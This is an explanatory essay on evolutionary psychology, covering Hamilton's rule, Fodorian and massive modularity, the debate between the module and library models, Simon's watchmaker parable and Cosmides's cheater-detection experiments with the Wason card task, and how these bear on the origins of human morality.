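# Evolutionary psychology, the modular mind and the origins of human morality

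## What is a mental module, and why does it bear on morality?

Evolutionary psychologists use evolutionary biology and what is known about human prehistory to work out how the mind works. They treat the brain as an organ that processes information and ask which problems its parts evolved to solve. Many think the mind is a large collection of special-purpose mechanisms, called modules. One module might recognise faces and another might guide the choice of a mate, much as the heart pumps blood and the liver breaks down poisons.

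The idea matters for ethics because some researchers explain morality in the same way. Human values are the things people care about for their own sake, and morality is the part of those values that concerns what is right and how to treat others. If guilt and the sense of fairness come from mechanisms that evolved in one lineage of social primates, a mind with a different history might have neither. Whether that follows depends on several separate claims, which require a few terms from biology and cognitive science.

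### Adaptations and the ancestral environment

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce, so it need not benefit its owner now. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give the example of the taste for sweet things, which helped people for whom ripe fruit was scarce but harms people who live among fast-food restaurants.

Many useful abilities are by-products of adaptations. People can skateboard because they inherited a fine sense of balance, which evolved for walking on two legs. Cosmides and Tooby consider writing a by-product of mechanisms for learning spoken language. They require evidence of design before they count a trait as an adaptation. The trait should have many features that suit it to some ancestral problem, the fit should be too good for chance, and no by-product explanation should be better. A moral sentiment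 would have to meet the same criteria to count as an adaptation.

The relevant problems are those of the ancestral environment, known technically as the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". For more than 99 per cent of their evolutionary history, human ancestors lived as hunter-gatherers in nomadic bands of a few dozen people. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, which Cosmides and Tooby consider too recent for selection to have built complex new mental machinery. They point out that people learn to fear snakes more easily than electric sockets, although sockets are more dangerous in most American communities. The term refers to whatever conditions favoured a given trait over its rivals, so it covers different conditions for different traits rather than a single place or period. Natural light stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years while the vertebrate eye evolved,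 whereas the conditions that led human fathers to provide for their children appear to be less than two million years old.

### Inclusive fitness

Moral conduct often means giving something up to help someone else, and natural selection would seem to weed out any inherited tendency to do that. The biologist William Hamilton partly explained why such a tendency can survive. A gene can spread by helping its carrier reproduce or by leading its carrier to help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) gave the name "inclusive fitness" to, roughly, an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, with each effect weighted by how closely the two are related.

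The condition for helping to spread is known as Hamilton's rule. As *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states it, natural selection favours a social behaviour when

*rb* − *c* > 0

where *c* is the cost to the individual who acts, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the genetic relatedness between them. Costs and benefits are in units of reproduction. For full siblings *r* is one half. Suppose an alarm call costs the caller one offspring on average and lets a sibling raise three more. Then *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and calling spreads. If the listener is a first cousin, with *r* at one eighth, *rb* is only 0.375 and the caller's genes do better if it keeps quiet.

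Field biologists have estimated the quantities in the rule. Among long-tailed tits, small birds in which some adults help to feed another pair's chicks, helpers survive less well than other adults. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports that a helper adds about 0.29 males to the next breeding generation from the brood it feeds. The helper's average relatedness to that brood is 0.16, little more than between cousins, so its gain is about 0.047. This exceeds the helper's loss, which is 0.029 when weighted in the same way.

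Hamilton wrote only that each organism should evolve so that it "appears to be attempting" to maximise its inclusive fitness, which is not a claim about motives. Cosmides and Tooby reject the idea that people have fitness as a goal. A mother who risks her life for her child acts out of love for the child. The evolutionary claim is that whatever produces such love became common because it helped children like hers to survive. Biologists dispute how much Hamilton's rule explains. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that in its most general form the rule holds for all natural selection, including cases where *r* is zero.

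### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor established the word "module" in cognitive science. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he declined to define it strictly and said he would call a system modular if it was modular "to some interesting extent". He described nine features that tend to occur together, and a system counts as a Fodorian module if it has most of them to a fair degree. The explanations and examples below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

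| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system deals with a narrow subject matter | Colour perception; parsing sentences |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever the right input arrives | English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | The person is aware of the result but not of the steps | A listener grasps the meaning and never notices the analysis of sounds |
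| Speed | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech aloud with a lag of about a quarter of a second |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot consult most of what the person knows | Visual illusions persist after the viewer learns the truth |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general | Vision may deliver "dog", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuitry | An area that responds to motion |
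| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can remove one ability and spare the rest | Some brain injuries abolish face recognition alone |
| Characteristic development | It appears on a regular schedule | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

Encapsulation is the most important property of a module. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, explained it with the blink reflex. You may be certain that an old friend would never poke you in the eye, but you will still blink if his finger comes at your face fast enough. Your knowledge of his character can't affect the reflex. Vision is much more sophisticated than a blink, since it has to infer solid objects from patterns of light, but Fodor thought it was encapsulated too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal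 to someone who has just measured them.

Fodor confined modules to perception and language. He argued that a system for forming beliefs could not be encapsulated, because anything a person knows might bear on what she ought to believe. In science, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone could see the connection. By that standard, moral judgment looks like ordinary thinking and so an unlikely candidate for a module. To decide whether a friend wrongly broke a promise, one may need to know what she meant by it, what she knew at the time and whether the trains were running.

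### The broader sense

Evolutionary psychologists kept the word "module" but dropped most of the list of features. Cosmides and Tooby picture a module as a minicomputer dedicated to one problem, and add that other circuits must combine the results. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines a module by its functional specialisation, meaning that it handles certain information in ways suited to a certain job. The paper compares modules to bodily organs. Skin, the liver and the eye each have their own function, but no single checklist of features fits all three. A module in this sense can be slow and can draw on a great deal of outside information. For example, an internet search engine, a case the paper takes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, is highly specialised and has access to the entire web.

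Researchers then have to find out how encapsulated each system is. Paul Rozin and his colleagues offered people fudge in the shape of faeces. The participants knew it was fudge but were still reluctant to eat it. Barrett and Kurzban take this to show that the knowledge that the object is harmless does not reach the system that generates disgust. Other kinds of information may still reach it.

Critics call the looser definition banal, since nearly everyone accepts that parts of the mind do different jobs. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the two camps have misunderstood each other. On their reading, Fodor described the mind from the standpoint of a person who finds some of its workings outside her control, while evolutionary psychologists describe a set of mechanisms and treat the "person" as just more mechanisms. Pietraszewski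 and Wertz would stop using the unqualified word "module" altogether. It is too common in the literature to avoid, so from here on "module" means a mental mechanism specialised for a particular function, and "Fodorian module" means a module in Fodor's stricter sense.

### Specialised, innate and encapsulated are different properties

A mechanism is domain-specific if it works on one kind of problem or content, and domain-general if it works on any. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses judgment as an example. On a domain-general view, people use the same faculty to judge questions of mathematics, politics and music. Franz Joseph Gall, writing at the end of the eighteenth century, instead proposed separate faculties for music and mathematics.

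A trait is innate if it develops reliably without the person learning it from experience of the relevant subject matter. It need not be present at birth. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of teeth, which infants lack but nobody learns to grow. Innate traits also depend on the environment. In what Barrett and Kurzban call "reliable development", genes and environment together produce the same functional outcome in each generation, as long as the environment resembles the ancestral one in the ways that matter. An unusual environment may produce a different outcome.

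Face recognition shows that a mechanism can be specialised without being innate. Babies less than ten minutes old turn their eyes and heads towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions of them. They have had almost no time to learn about faces, so some attraction to them is plausibly innate. But nobody is born able to recognise a particular colleague. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that the brain probably builds a small module-like structure for each familiar face, although no genes exist for recognising that colleague. Such a structure is learned, yet it is about as specialised as a mechanism can be.

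An innate system can still be open to outside information. You may fail to notice a colleague in a foreign airport whom you would recognise immediately at work, so recognition evidently uses expectations about who is likely to be where. Even if further research showed that the adult face system was entirely innate, it would still use that sort of information, and so would not be fully encapsulated. Evidence that a moral response is specialised therefore does not establish that it is innate, and evidence that it is innate does not establish that reasons and circumstances cannot affect it.

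### The "standard social science model"

Tooby and Cosmides set out their programme in the 1992 volume *The Adapted Mind* as an alternative to what they called the standard social science model. On this model, the mind begins more or less as a blank slate, and human nature amounts to a capacity to absorb culture. The mind has a few general-purpose abilities, such as learning and imitation, which work the same way on every subject. A child acquires her language, her attitude to incest and her ideas about friendship through the same processes, and the content of all three comes from the surrounding culture.

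Cosmides and Tooby regard "innate or learned?" as a bad question, since learning itself requires a mechanism that nobody learned. In their words, "3-pound bowls of oatmeal do not learn, but 3-pound brains do". They do not claim that everything is instinct. The dispute is about how many unlearned mechanisms there are and how specialised they are.

Critics call the model a caricature. The philosopher Robert Richardson described it as half of a false choice between an obviously untenable view and that of Cosmides and Tooby. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson called it a straw man. According to another philosopher, Neil Levy, no one has ever believed in a blank slate, not even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. A more serious rival is the general-learning view, according to which people learn most of their mental abilities through a few domain-general processes, guided by innate drives. These drives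 are built-in sources of reward, aversion or attention that steer what a creature learns and wants.

### The argument from modules to morality

The smell of dung repels people but attracts female dung flies, which lay their eggs on it. Cosmides and Tooby use this example to show that the stimulus alone explains neither reaction. The reactions differ because the two species inherited different neural circuits. William James, a founder of experimental psychology, made a similar point in 1890 about a broody hen, which would presumably find it monstrous that any creature could fail to be fascinated by a nestful of eggs. Applying the same reasoning to right and wrong gives an argument in five steps.

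1. The mind consists of many evolved special-purpose mechanisms. In the strongest version, massive modularity, this covers reasoning and judgment as well as perception.
2. Moral judgment and moral motivation come from some of these mechanisms. This is a further claim, since someone could accept modules for vision and still think that children pick up morality as they pick up table manners.
3. A different evolutionary history would have produced different mechanisms, and with them different values. The term for this is evolutionary contingency: the degree to which a trait would have been different had evolution gone differently.
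4. A mind without the human history lacks the human mechanisms. The mind in question might belong to another intelligent species, or to a machine.
5. Nothing else would supply the same values. Without this step the argument leaves room for other routes, such as instruction or life in a society. Children learn to read by such a route, although none of their distant ancestors had a script.

If all five hold, a mind with a different history would not share human moral concerns, but it could still know a great deal about human ethics. An anthropologist can understand a foreign code of honour well enough to predict when a feud will break out, without feeling obliged to avenge anyone.

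## Why would evolution build a mind from special-purpose parts?

The argument from modules to morality starts with massive modularity, the thesis that reasoning and judgment also rely on evolved modules. Nobody can observe a module directly. Samuels (1998) pointed out in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* that nearly all the good experimental evidence at the time came from vision and language, where Fodor already accepted modules. Defenders of the thesis therefore relied heavily on theory, arguing that natural selection could hardly have produced any other kind of mind.

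### Specialists and generalists

Cosmides and Tooby start from the problems human ancestors had to solve to survive and reproduce, such as finding food, choosing mates, raising children and avoiding predators. A mechanism that deals with only one of these can be fast and reliable because its design need not compromise to meet the demands of the others. As they put it, "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none". Selection favours better solutions, so it should have produced a mind with many specialised mechanisms. The philosopher Carruthers, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, adds that evolution typically proceeds by "bolting on" new special-purpose parts. Sense organs are specialised in the same way, since no animal has a single organ that does the work of eyes, ears and nose.

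Cosmides and Tooby illustrate the point with a woman who chooses a mate by the same taste preferences she uses to choose food, and who would end up with a very strange mate. Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, replies that the example confuses the behaviour that solves a problem with the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Suppose a girl learns to choose peaches by copying her parents, who pick plump and juicy ones. If she later chooses a husband by copying too, she will use the standards other women use for men, not the ones her parents use for peaches. One general mechanism, social learning, has given her different standards for different problems. Buller claims only that different solutions need not come from different mechanisms, not that people really choose mates this way. His example assumes that the girl can tell which of the actions she sees belong to which problem, and that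 ability needs explaining too.

Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, objects that selection keeps the best variant available in a population, which may be far from the best design an engineer could imagine. Villena adds that the competing designs included more than a mind of many modules and a mind with one all-purpose device, and that it is hard to say how many problems there were. Choosing a mate could count as one problem or as dozens, since it involves judging health, kinship, reliability and much else. Without a principled way to count the problems, no one can use them to work out how many mechanisms to expect.

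### The library model

Samuels grants, for the sake of argument, that evolution equips minds with specialised solutions, but he denies that these have to be specialised mechanisms. On what he calls the library model, people are born with bodies of information about particular subjects, such as the behaviour of solid objects or the minds of other people. A few domain-general processes draw on all of this information, as one reader can use every shelf in a library. Perception and language may still be modular on this model, but reasoning is not.

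The library consists of representations that can be true or false and do nothing until some process uses them, whereas a module is itself a process. A mind could therefore contain a great deal of innate, domain-specific information but have hardly any modules outside perception and language.

Samuels thinks Cosmides and Tooby overlooked the possibility of a general reasoner with a large store of specialized knowledge because they were arguing against a different kind of device. They describe a perfectly general problem-solver as one that knows only what is true of every situation in any conceivable universe. Samuels agrees that such a device would usually perform worse than a set of specialized modules. But a general reasoner with specialized knowledge treats different problems differently, and he found no argument that modules would outperform it.

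### Too many options

Another argument, made by Cosmides and Tooby, is that a system with no specialised knowledge of what is relevant would be too slow for any biological problem of ordinary complexity, because it would have to evaluate every option it could define. The number of options multiplies with each step of a plan, which computer scientists call a combinatorial explosion. If a plan has ten steps, with ten possible actions at each, there are ten billion possible plans. A creature that could evaluate a thousand of them every second would need nearly four months to get through them all.

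The library model has an easy answer, since innate information could rule out most options in advance. For example, a forager who innately expects food to grow on plants would not have to look for it under every stone.

Carruthers has a more ambitious version of the argument. He assumes that mental processes are computations, and that no computation could finish in time if it had to consult everything a person believes. He infers that the mind must consist of systems that each ignore most of what the person knows. Fodor accepted both premises, but he was convinced that ordinary reasoning does draw on everything a person believes, so he concluded that cognitive science had no idea how reasoning works. Carruthers thinks it more likely that Fodor was wrong about reasoning.

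Carruthers holds that a module can ignore most of a person's beliefs without being limited to a fixed set of them. His example is a very simple planning module. It takes the creature's strongest desire and searches memory for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will get that". If the action is possible here and now, the creature does it. Otherwise the module searches for a way to make it possible, and after a set number of steps it stops and moves to the next desire. Few beliefs will ever enter this search, although any of them might. Carruthers admits that human planning is much richer.

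Villena objects that a general reasoner could also use shortcuts and stopping rules. Modules may be one way to keep thinking manageable, but Carruthers's argument requires them to be the only way.

### Facts that nobody could learn in one lifetime

Some of the facts that matter for reproduction show up only over many generations. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a general learner who works out that sex is necessary for having children. It still could not learn to avoid sex with relatives, because the costs of inbreeding, though large, are statistical, and one individual sees too few births to detect them. Hamilton's rule raises the same difficulty, because one can't tell by looking at a cousin how much help would best spread one's genes. Nor is there a general sign of failure to learn from, since the mistake to avoid in a trade, being cheated, is different from the mistake to avoid near a hungry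 lion.

Carruthers extends the point to desires. The biologists Robert Trivers and Dan Willard predicted in 1973 that, in species where some males father many offspring and others very few, high-status mothers should invest more in sons and low-status mothers more in daughters. Carruthers cites American data in which low-status women tended to wait longer before having a second child if their first was a girl, and breastfed daughters for longer. High-status women showed the opposite pattern. No mother works this out from a wish to have as many descendants as possible. If the pattern is real, evolution must have supplied a mechanism that produces the preference directly.

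According to Samuels, all this shows at most that some information is innate. A general reasoner could be born knowing that sex with siblings is a mistake, or even knowing Hamilton's rule. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, think evolution may have supplied even less. If experience alone cannot teach something, learning needs a further constraint, but this could be a tendency to notice certain things or find them rewarding, rather than a theory or a body of facts. They suggest that a newborn's attraction to face-like shapes could provide enough practice to develop a specialised ability to recognise faces.

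Samuels's reply works better for beliefs than for desires. Someone can know that inbreeding harms children and still feel no reluctance about it, so a library of facts would not be enough. A general reasoner would also need some innate goals or aversions, though these might be few and crude. Innate information and aversions come from a lineage's history just as much as modules do, so human values could depend on that history even if massive modularity is false. For the argument about morality, how much of the content of those values is innate, and how specific it is, matters more than whether the mind is massively modular.

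### The two watchmakers

Carruthers has also argued that a complex mind could only have evolved in separable parts. In Villena's account of the argument, evolution builds organisms in small steps, and complex systems that arise this way need to be modular. The human mind is a complex biological system, so it should be modular too.

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who in 1962 illustrated it with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus builds each watch in a single run, and if the telephone rings before he has finished, the watch falls to pieces. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable unit, then ten units into a larger one, and then ten of the larger units into a watch. If the telephone interrupts her, she loses only the unit she is assembling.

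Suppose that each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption that destroys the current assembly. Let *p* be that chance, and let *E*(*n*) be the average number of additions needed to complete an assembly of *n* parts. To complete it, the watchmaker must first put together *n* − 1 parts and then add one more, and with probability *p* that last addition fails and the work starts again. So

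*E*(*n*) = *E*(*n* − 1) + 1 + *p* × *E*(*n*)

Starting from *E*(0) = 0, this gives

*E*(*n*) = [1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ − 1] / *p*

Hora has more assemblies to complete. Each watch requires 100 small units, 10 larger ones and the final assembly, which makes 111.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in each assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Chance of completing an assembly at the first attempt | about 1 in 23,000 | about 9 in 10 |
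| Average additions per assembly | about 2,316,000 | about 10.6 |
| Average additions per watch | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 |

Tempus has to do nearly 2,000 times as much work. At five seconds per addition, Hora finishes a watch in about an hour and 40 minutes, while Tempus needs 134 days working nonstop. The gap depends heavily on how often they are interrupted. If the chance of interruption falls to 0.1 per cent, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,116, so her method saves only a third of the work.

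Half a watch is useless, but every ancestor of a modern human had a mind that worked well enough for its owner to have children. Unlike a watchmaker, a lineage does not start again from loose parts when something goes wrong. For evolution, the more relevant benefit of separable parts is that selection can improve one without spoiling the others.

Villena accepts that complex things tend to evolve as hierarchies of parts, but notes that this doesn't show what the parts of a mind are like. They need not work on narrow subjects or ignore most of what the person knows. The argument succeeds if "module" means only a separable mechanism with its own function. Villena suspects that every mental mechanism is a module in that sense.

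Woodward and Cowie doubt that mental abilities are separable enough for selection to change one without changing others. Selection can change the colour of an animal's skin and leave almost everything else alone, but it cannot easily change the number of lungs, because the genes involved also govern the symmetry of the whole body. They suspect that many mental abilities are more like the number of lungs than the colour of skin. Selection also tends to reuse what is already there. Feathers, for example, first kept animals warm and later helped them to fly. In vision, the processes that identify objects may also help to judge depth, and judging depth draws on several mechanisms that evolved at different times.

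Carruthers anticipates some of this. He expects many modules to be clumsy assemblies of older parts, and he allows different modules to share components. The concession is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from the watchmakers, because the more components two modules share, the harder it is for selection to alter one without changing the other.

### How would the modules work together?

Fodor wrote that "mechanisms that operate as modules presuppose mechanisms that don't". If one module handles social exchange and another handles physical danger, something has to recognise that a neighbour's offer belongs to the first and a loose boulder to the second. Whatever does the sorting must handle both, so it is less specialised than either module. Adding another module to do the sorting would only raise the same problem for that module. The senses alone are unlikely to be able to do it, since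 exchanges have no characteristic colour or sound.

The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered this in *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005) by comparing modules to enzymes. Enzymes in a cell mix with thousands of kinds of molecule and act only on those that fit them, so nothing has to send each molecule to the right enzyme. Modules might likewise have access to a common pool of information and each respond only to items of the right form, which would remove the need for a central sorter. The comparison doesn't explain how the neighbour's offer comes to have a form that an exchange module can recognise. Other narrow mechanisms may give it that form, but someone would have to show that they can.

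Fodor's other objection is that almost anything a person believes can bear on an ordinary inference. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* gives the example of a woman who wakes up, sees a wet street and infers that it has rained. On the first of the month she doesn't infer this, because she remembers that cleaners wash the street that day. Sperber thinks competition between modules could explain the difference without any part of her mind surveying all her beliefs. Modules compete because there are never enough mental resources to run them all at once. When the wet street and the date are both on her mind, the memory of the cleaners becomes more salient, and the process that uses it gets the resources. Her thinking as a whole responds to context even though each process is narrow. Sperber presents this only as a possibility that Fodor had not ruled out.

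Woodward and Cowie apply the objection to a harder case, deciding whether to cooperate with someone. A person may need to consider the other's reputation, her own debts, what her family will think and whether it will probably rain before the harvest. No fixed order of modules could suit every such decision. A special module for combining the others' results would have to judge which results matter, decide what outcome is desirable and work out how to bring it about. Woodward and Cowie say such a module would just be Fodor's general-purpose reasoner under another name. They also admit that they cannot explain how people make these decisions.

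Carruthers proposes that language does the combining, since a sentence can bring together ideas from any subject. His main evidence comes from navigation experiments. If experimenters show a rat where food is in a rectangular box and then disorient the rat, it searches the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls, equally often. It does so even when one wall has a distinctive pattern or smell. Young children do the same in a room with one coloured wall. Adults normally use the colour, but they lose this ability while repeating speech aloud. Repeating a complicated rhythm does not have that effect. The results suggest that language helps people combine the colour of a wall with the shape of a room, which is a much smaller task than weighing up a decision to cooperate.

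### The case for general intelligence

A specialised mechanism can evolve only for a problem that keeps recurring. Woodward and Cowie point to evidence that the climate and social surroundings of early humans were highly unstable, which would have favoured an ability to learn and change behaviour within a lifetime. The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald therefore argue that general intelligence is itself an adaptation that lets people pursue their goals in unfamiliar conditions.

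In *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, Egeland (2022) writes that defenders of massive modularity "no longer seem to have the upper hand". People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounts for much of the difference between individuals. This is some evidence of a general mechanism, but good health or nutrition could produce the same pattern by improving many separate modules at once. Associative learning also appears to be general, in animals as well as humans, since it can link many different kinds of event.

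Buller proposes that the main human adaptation is the brain's plasticity, its general capacity to form specialised structures in response to its surroundings. He compares it to the immune system. Evolution produced the process that makes antibodies, but a particular antibody exists because the body met a particular germ. In the same way, an adult mind could contain many specialised mechanisms that selection never shaped. Whether brains develop like this is a question for neuroscience.

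Massive modularity does not rule out flexible thought. Barrett and Kurzban argue that natural selection shaped slow, deliberate reasoning as much as any reflex, and that researchers can discover its functions and design too. Carruthers adds that many modules exist to learn. But neither point settles whether some of the mechanisms behind deliberate reasoning are general-purpose.

### Are the two sides talking past each other?

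Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that the two camps misunderstand each other because they describe the mind at different levels. Vanilla ice cream can be described by its taste or by the molecules of vanillin in it. Both descriptions are correct, and a diagram of the molecule is not wrong to leave out the taste. Pietraszewski and Wertz distinguish three levels of description for the mind. The intentional level describes a person who has beliefs, pays attention and makes decisions. The functional level describes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes the physical brain.

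Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor at the intentional level and evolutionary psychologists at the functional level. At the functional level, a person's beliefs never all come together in one place, so it makes no sense to ask whether a mechanism is cut off from that place. They find the same confusion in an objection by Chiappe and Russell Gardner, who wrote that with new problems "sometimes we actually have to think". The "we" belongs to the intentional level, while a functional account would describe the mechanisms that do the thinking. At the functional level, they argue, massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic" because selection is the only known source of biological complexity, so the mind can consist only of evolved functions, their by-products and noise.

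In *Making sense of the modularity debate*, Egeland (2024) replies that many people on both sides mean something more definite. They take modules to be domain-specific, meaning that each handles a narrow subject, and it does not follow from Darwin's theory that all mental mechanisms are like this. Theorists can derive Hamilton's rule from a general equation for how selection changes a trait, with a few further assumptions, but nobody can derive domain specificity from that equation. Egeland also thinks that Pietraszewski and Wertz read too much into the word "we", since biologists often write as if genes were scheming without believing that they are. He wants researchers to state which of Fodor's features they mean by "module" and at what level they are working.

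Villena also treats the debate as more than a dispute about words. He concludes that the theoretical arguments fail to establish massive modularity, but that it is still a useful source of hypotheses. For instance, the hypothesis that anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment predicts that people will be less angry about a harm if the person who caused it gained a great deal from it. An experiment found this effect. The result supports the hypothesis about anger but does not show that the rest of the mind is modular.

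Some of the disagreements are about words. One example is a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "if *p*, then *q*" and "*p*", and concludes that *q*. Sperber and Fodor agree about what this device does, but Sperber counts it as a module because it consults no other information, and Fodor does not, since it works on every subject. Similarly, Carruthers might call a general reasoner with a good stopping rule a module, while Villena might not.

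Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether any human mechanisms work on a wide range of subjects and whether each mechanism has its own brain circuitry. The difference between modules and a library is also factual, although it is hard to test. Samuels discusses a task in which a child watches Sally put a marble in one place and Anne move it while Sally is away, and must then say where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds answer correctly, but many autistic adolescents and adults find such tasks difficult, even with intelligence in the normal range. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually involves low general intelligence, routinely pass.

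The contrast between autism and Williams syndrome suggests that there is a module for understanding other minds, damaged in autism and intact in Williams syndrome, but damage to a body of information would produce the same contrast. Carruthers objected that teaching should then supply the missing information. Samuels answered that the damage might affect the part of the brain that stores such information, so people would not retain what they were taught. People with Williams syndrome do fail harder tests of understanding other minds. They may have a partly damaged module, or their information may be intact and their general reasoning too weak to make full use of it.

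## Do people have a special mechanism for detecting cheaters?

General arguments about evolution could not show that reasoning depends on modules, so the case came to depend heavily on one series of experiments about cheating. Biologists' models of reciprocity imply that the exchange of favours can evolve only among creatures that notice who fails to return them. Cosmides (1989) therefore predicted, in *The logic of social exchange*, that the human mind contains procedures specialised for reasoning about exchange, including one that looks for cheaters. She defined a cheater as someone who takes a benefit without making the sacrifice, or meeting the requirement, on which it depended. Such a procedure would be closely related to morality but not sufficient for it, since a con artist may spot a cheater as quickly as anyone and see nothing wrong with cheating.

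### The four-card task

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the test in 1966. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is "If there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other." Which cards must you turn over to find out whether any of them breaks the rule?

The rule has the form "if P then Q", so only a card that combines P with not-Q can break it. You have to turn over the D, because it might have a number other than 3 on its back, and the 7, because it might have a D on its back. You can ignore the F, because the rule applies only to cards with a D. You can also ignore the 3, because it can have any letter on its back without breaking the rule. Most people choose the D alone, or the D and the 3.

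Now suppose that you work in a bar and must enforce a law that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. Each card represents a customer, with the drink on one side and the customer's age on the other. You would check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, and ignore the cola drinker and the 25-year-old. About three quarters of people get this right, although the two problems have the same structure.

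| Logical role | Letters and numbers | Drinking law | Any social exchange | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | D | Drinking beer | Benefit accepted | Yes |
| not-P | F | Drinking cola | Benefit not accepted | No |
| Q | 3 | 25 years old | Cost paid or requirement met | No |
| not-Q | 7 | 16 years old | Cost not paid or requirement not met | Yes |

Everyday subject matter is not enough to produce the improvement. Cosmides counted 19 earlier experiments with rules about food, transport, school and similar topics that involved no exchange. People did substantially better than with abstract rules in only three of them, but they did so in all 16 experiments with rules of the form "if you take the benefit, you must pay the cost".

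### Cassava root and tattoos

In the 1980s the usual explanation was familiarity. People have seen or heard of under-age drinkers, so the combination that breaks the law comes easily to mind. To test this, Cosmides invented rules that participants could not have seen before, such as "If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face". In one story, cassava root is a scarce aphrodisiac, only married men have tattoos, and the elders disapprove of sex between unmarried people. This makes the rule a social contract, her term for a rule that makes a benefit depend on a cost or requirement. In another story, tattooed men live where cassava grows, so the same words only describe who eats what.

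She ran four experiments, each with 24 Harvard undergraduates who solved four problems apiece. Two experiments presented the contract as a law and two as a private bargain between two people. Experiments 3 and 4 also switched the two halves of the rule, giving "If a man has a tattoo on his face, he eats cassava root". The logically correct choice is then to check the tattooed man and the man who is not eating cassava, neither of whom can be cheating. Someone looking for cheaters would instead choose the man without a tattoo and the man who is eating cassava (the not-P and Q cards), a pair that people almost never choose on other versions of the task.

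| Experiment | Contract | Chose "benefit accepted" and "cost not paid" | Logical answer, unfamiliar descriptive rule | Logical answer, familiar transport rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, standard order | 75% | 21% | 46% |
| 2 | Private bargain, standard order | 71% | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | Law, switched | 67% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | Private bargain, switched | 75% | 25% | 58% |

Only one of the 48 participants who saw a switched contract gave the logical answer. So contracts do not just make people more logical, and familiarity can't explain the results either, since unfamiliar contracts did at least as well as a rule about taking the subway into Boston. (The difference from the transport rule was not statistically significant in the switched experiments.)

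The private bargains worked only if one party received his benefit before he had to give anything in return. In pilot studies without this delay, participants tended to choose only the "benefit accepted" card. Several explained that if one man turned up without what he had promised, the other would keep what he had brought.

A weakness of the switched rules is that their wording changed along with their order. The "must" was dropped because "If a man must have a tattoo, then he eats cassava root" is unnatural English. The story had also told participants what the elders forbade, so anyone who remembered the law as "no tattoo, no cassava" would pick the supposed cheater's cards whatever sentence was printed above them. The results show that people reason from the arrangement as they understand it, but not what kind of reasoning they use.

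### Changing sides

A neater way to separate cheating from logic is to keep the rule the same and change the role of the person checking it. Gigerenzer and Hug (1992), in *Domain-specific reasoning*, tested 93 students at the University of Konstanz. One of their rules gave a weekday off to any employee who worked at the weekend. Some students took the part of an employee, who is cheated if people work the weekend and get no day off. Of these, 75 per cent chose the cards for "worked on the weekend" and "did not get a day off". Others took the part of the employer, who is cheated if people take the day off without having worked the weekend. Of these, 61 per cent chose "did not work on the weekend" and "did get a day off", a pair that only 2 per cent of the "employees" chose. Rules about a company pension and a heating subsidy gave much the same result.

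This reversal is robust. Beller and Spada pooled six studies, including the one from Konstanz. From the usual perspective, 48 per cent of answers were P and not-Q and 3 per cent were not-P and Q. From the other party's perspective, the figures were 4 and 45 per cent. Some of the six studies came from researchers who explain the task differently, and any theory that includes what each party wants could accommodate the finding.

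Some rules can be abused by only one side. For example, a sender can put too little postage on a sealed letter, but the post office has no corresponding way to cheat. Konstanz students who took the sender's side should therefore have had no cheater to look for, but 28 per cent of them chose the not-P and Q cards, which would reveal unsealed letters with too much postage. None of the theories under test had predicted this. Gigerenzer and Hug suggested afterwards that people may also watch for bargains that leave them worse off.

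### Cheating or permission?

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed in 1985 that people use a broader scheme, which covers any rule of the form "if you are to take this action, you must first satisfy this precondition". People using this scheme check anyone who has taken the action, because it requires the precondition, and anyone who has not met the precondition, because they may not take the action. These checks lead them to the correct cards, and the scheme does not involve benefits or cheats.

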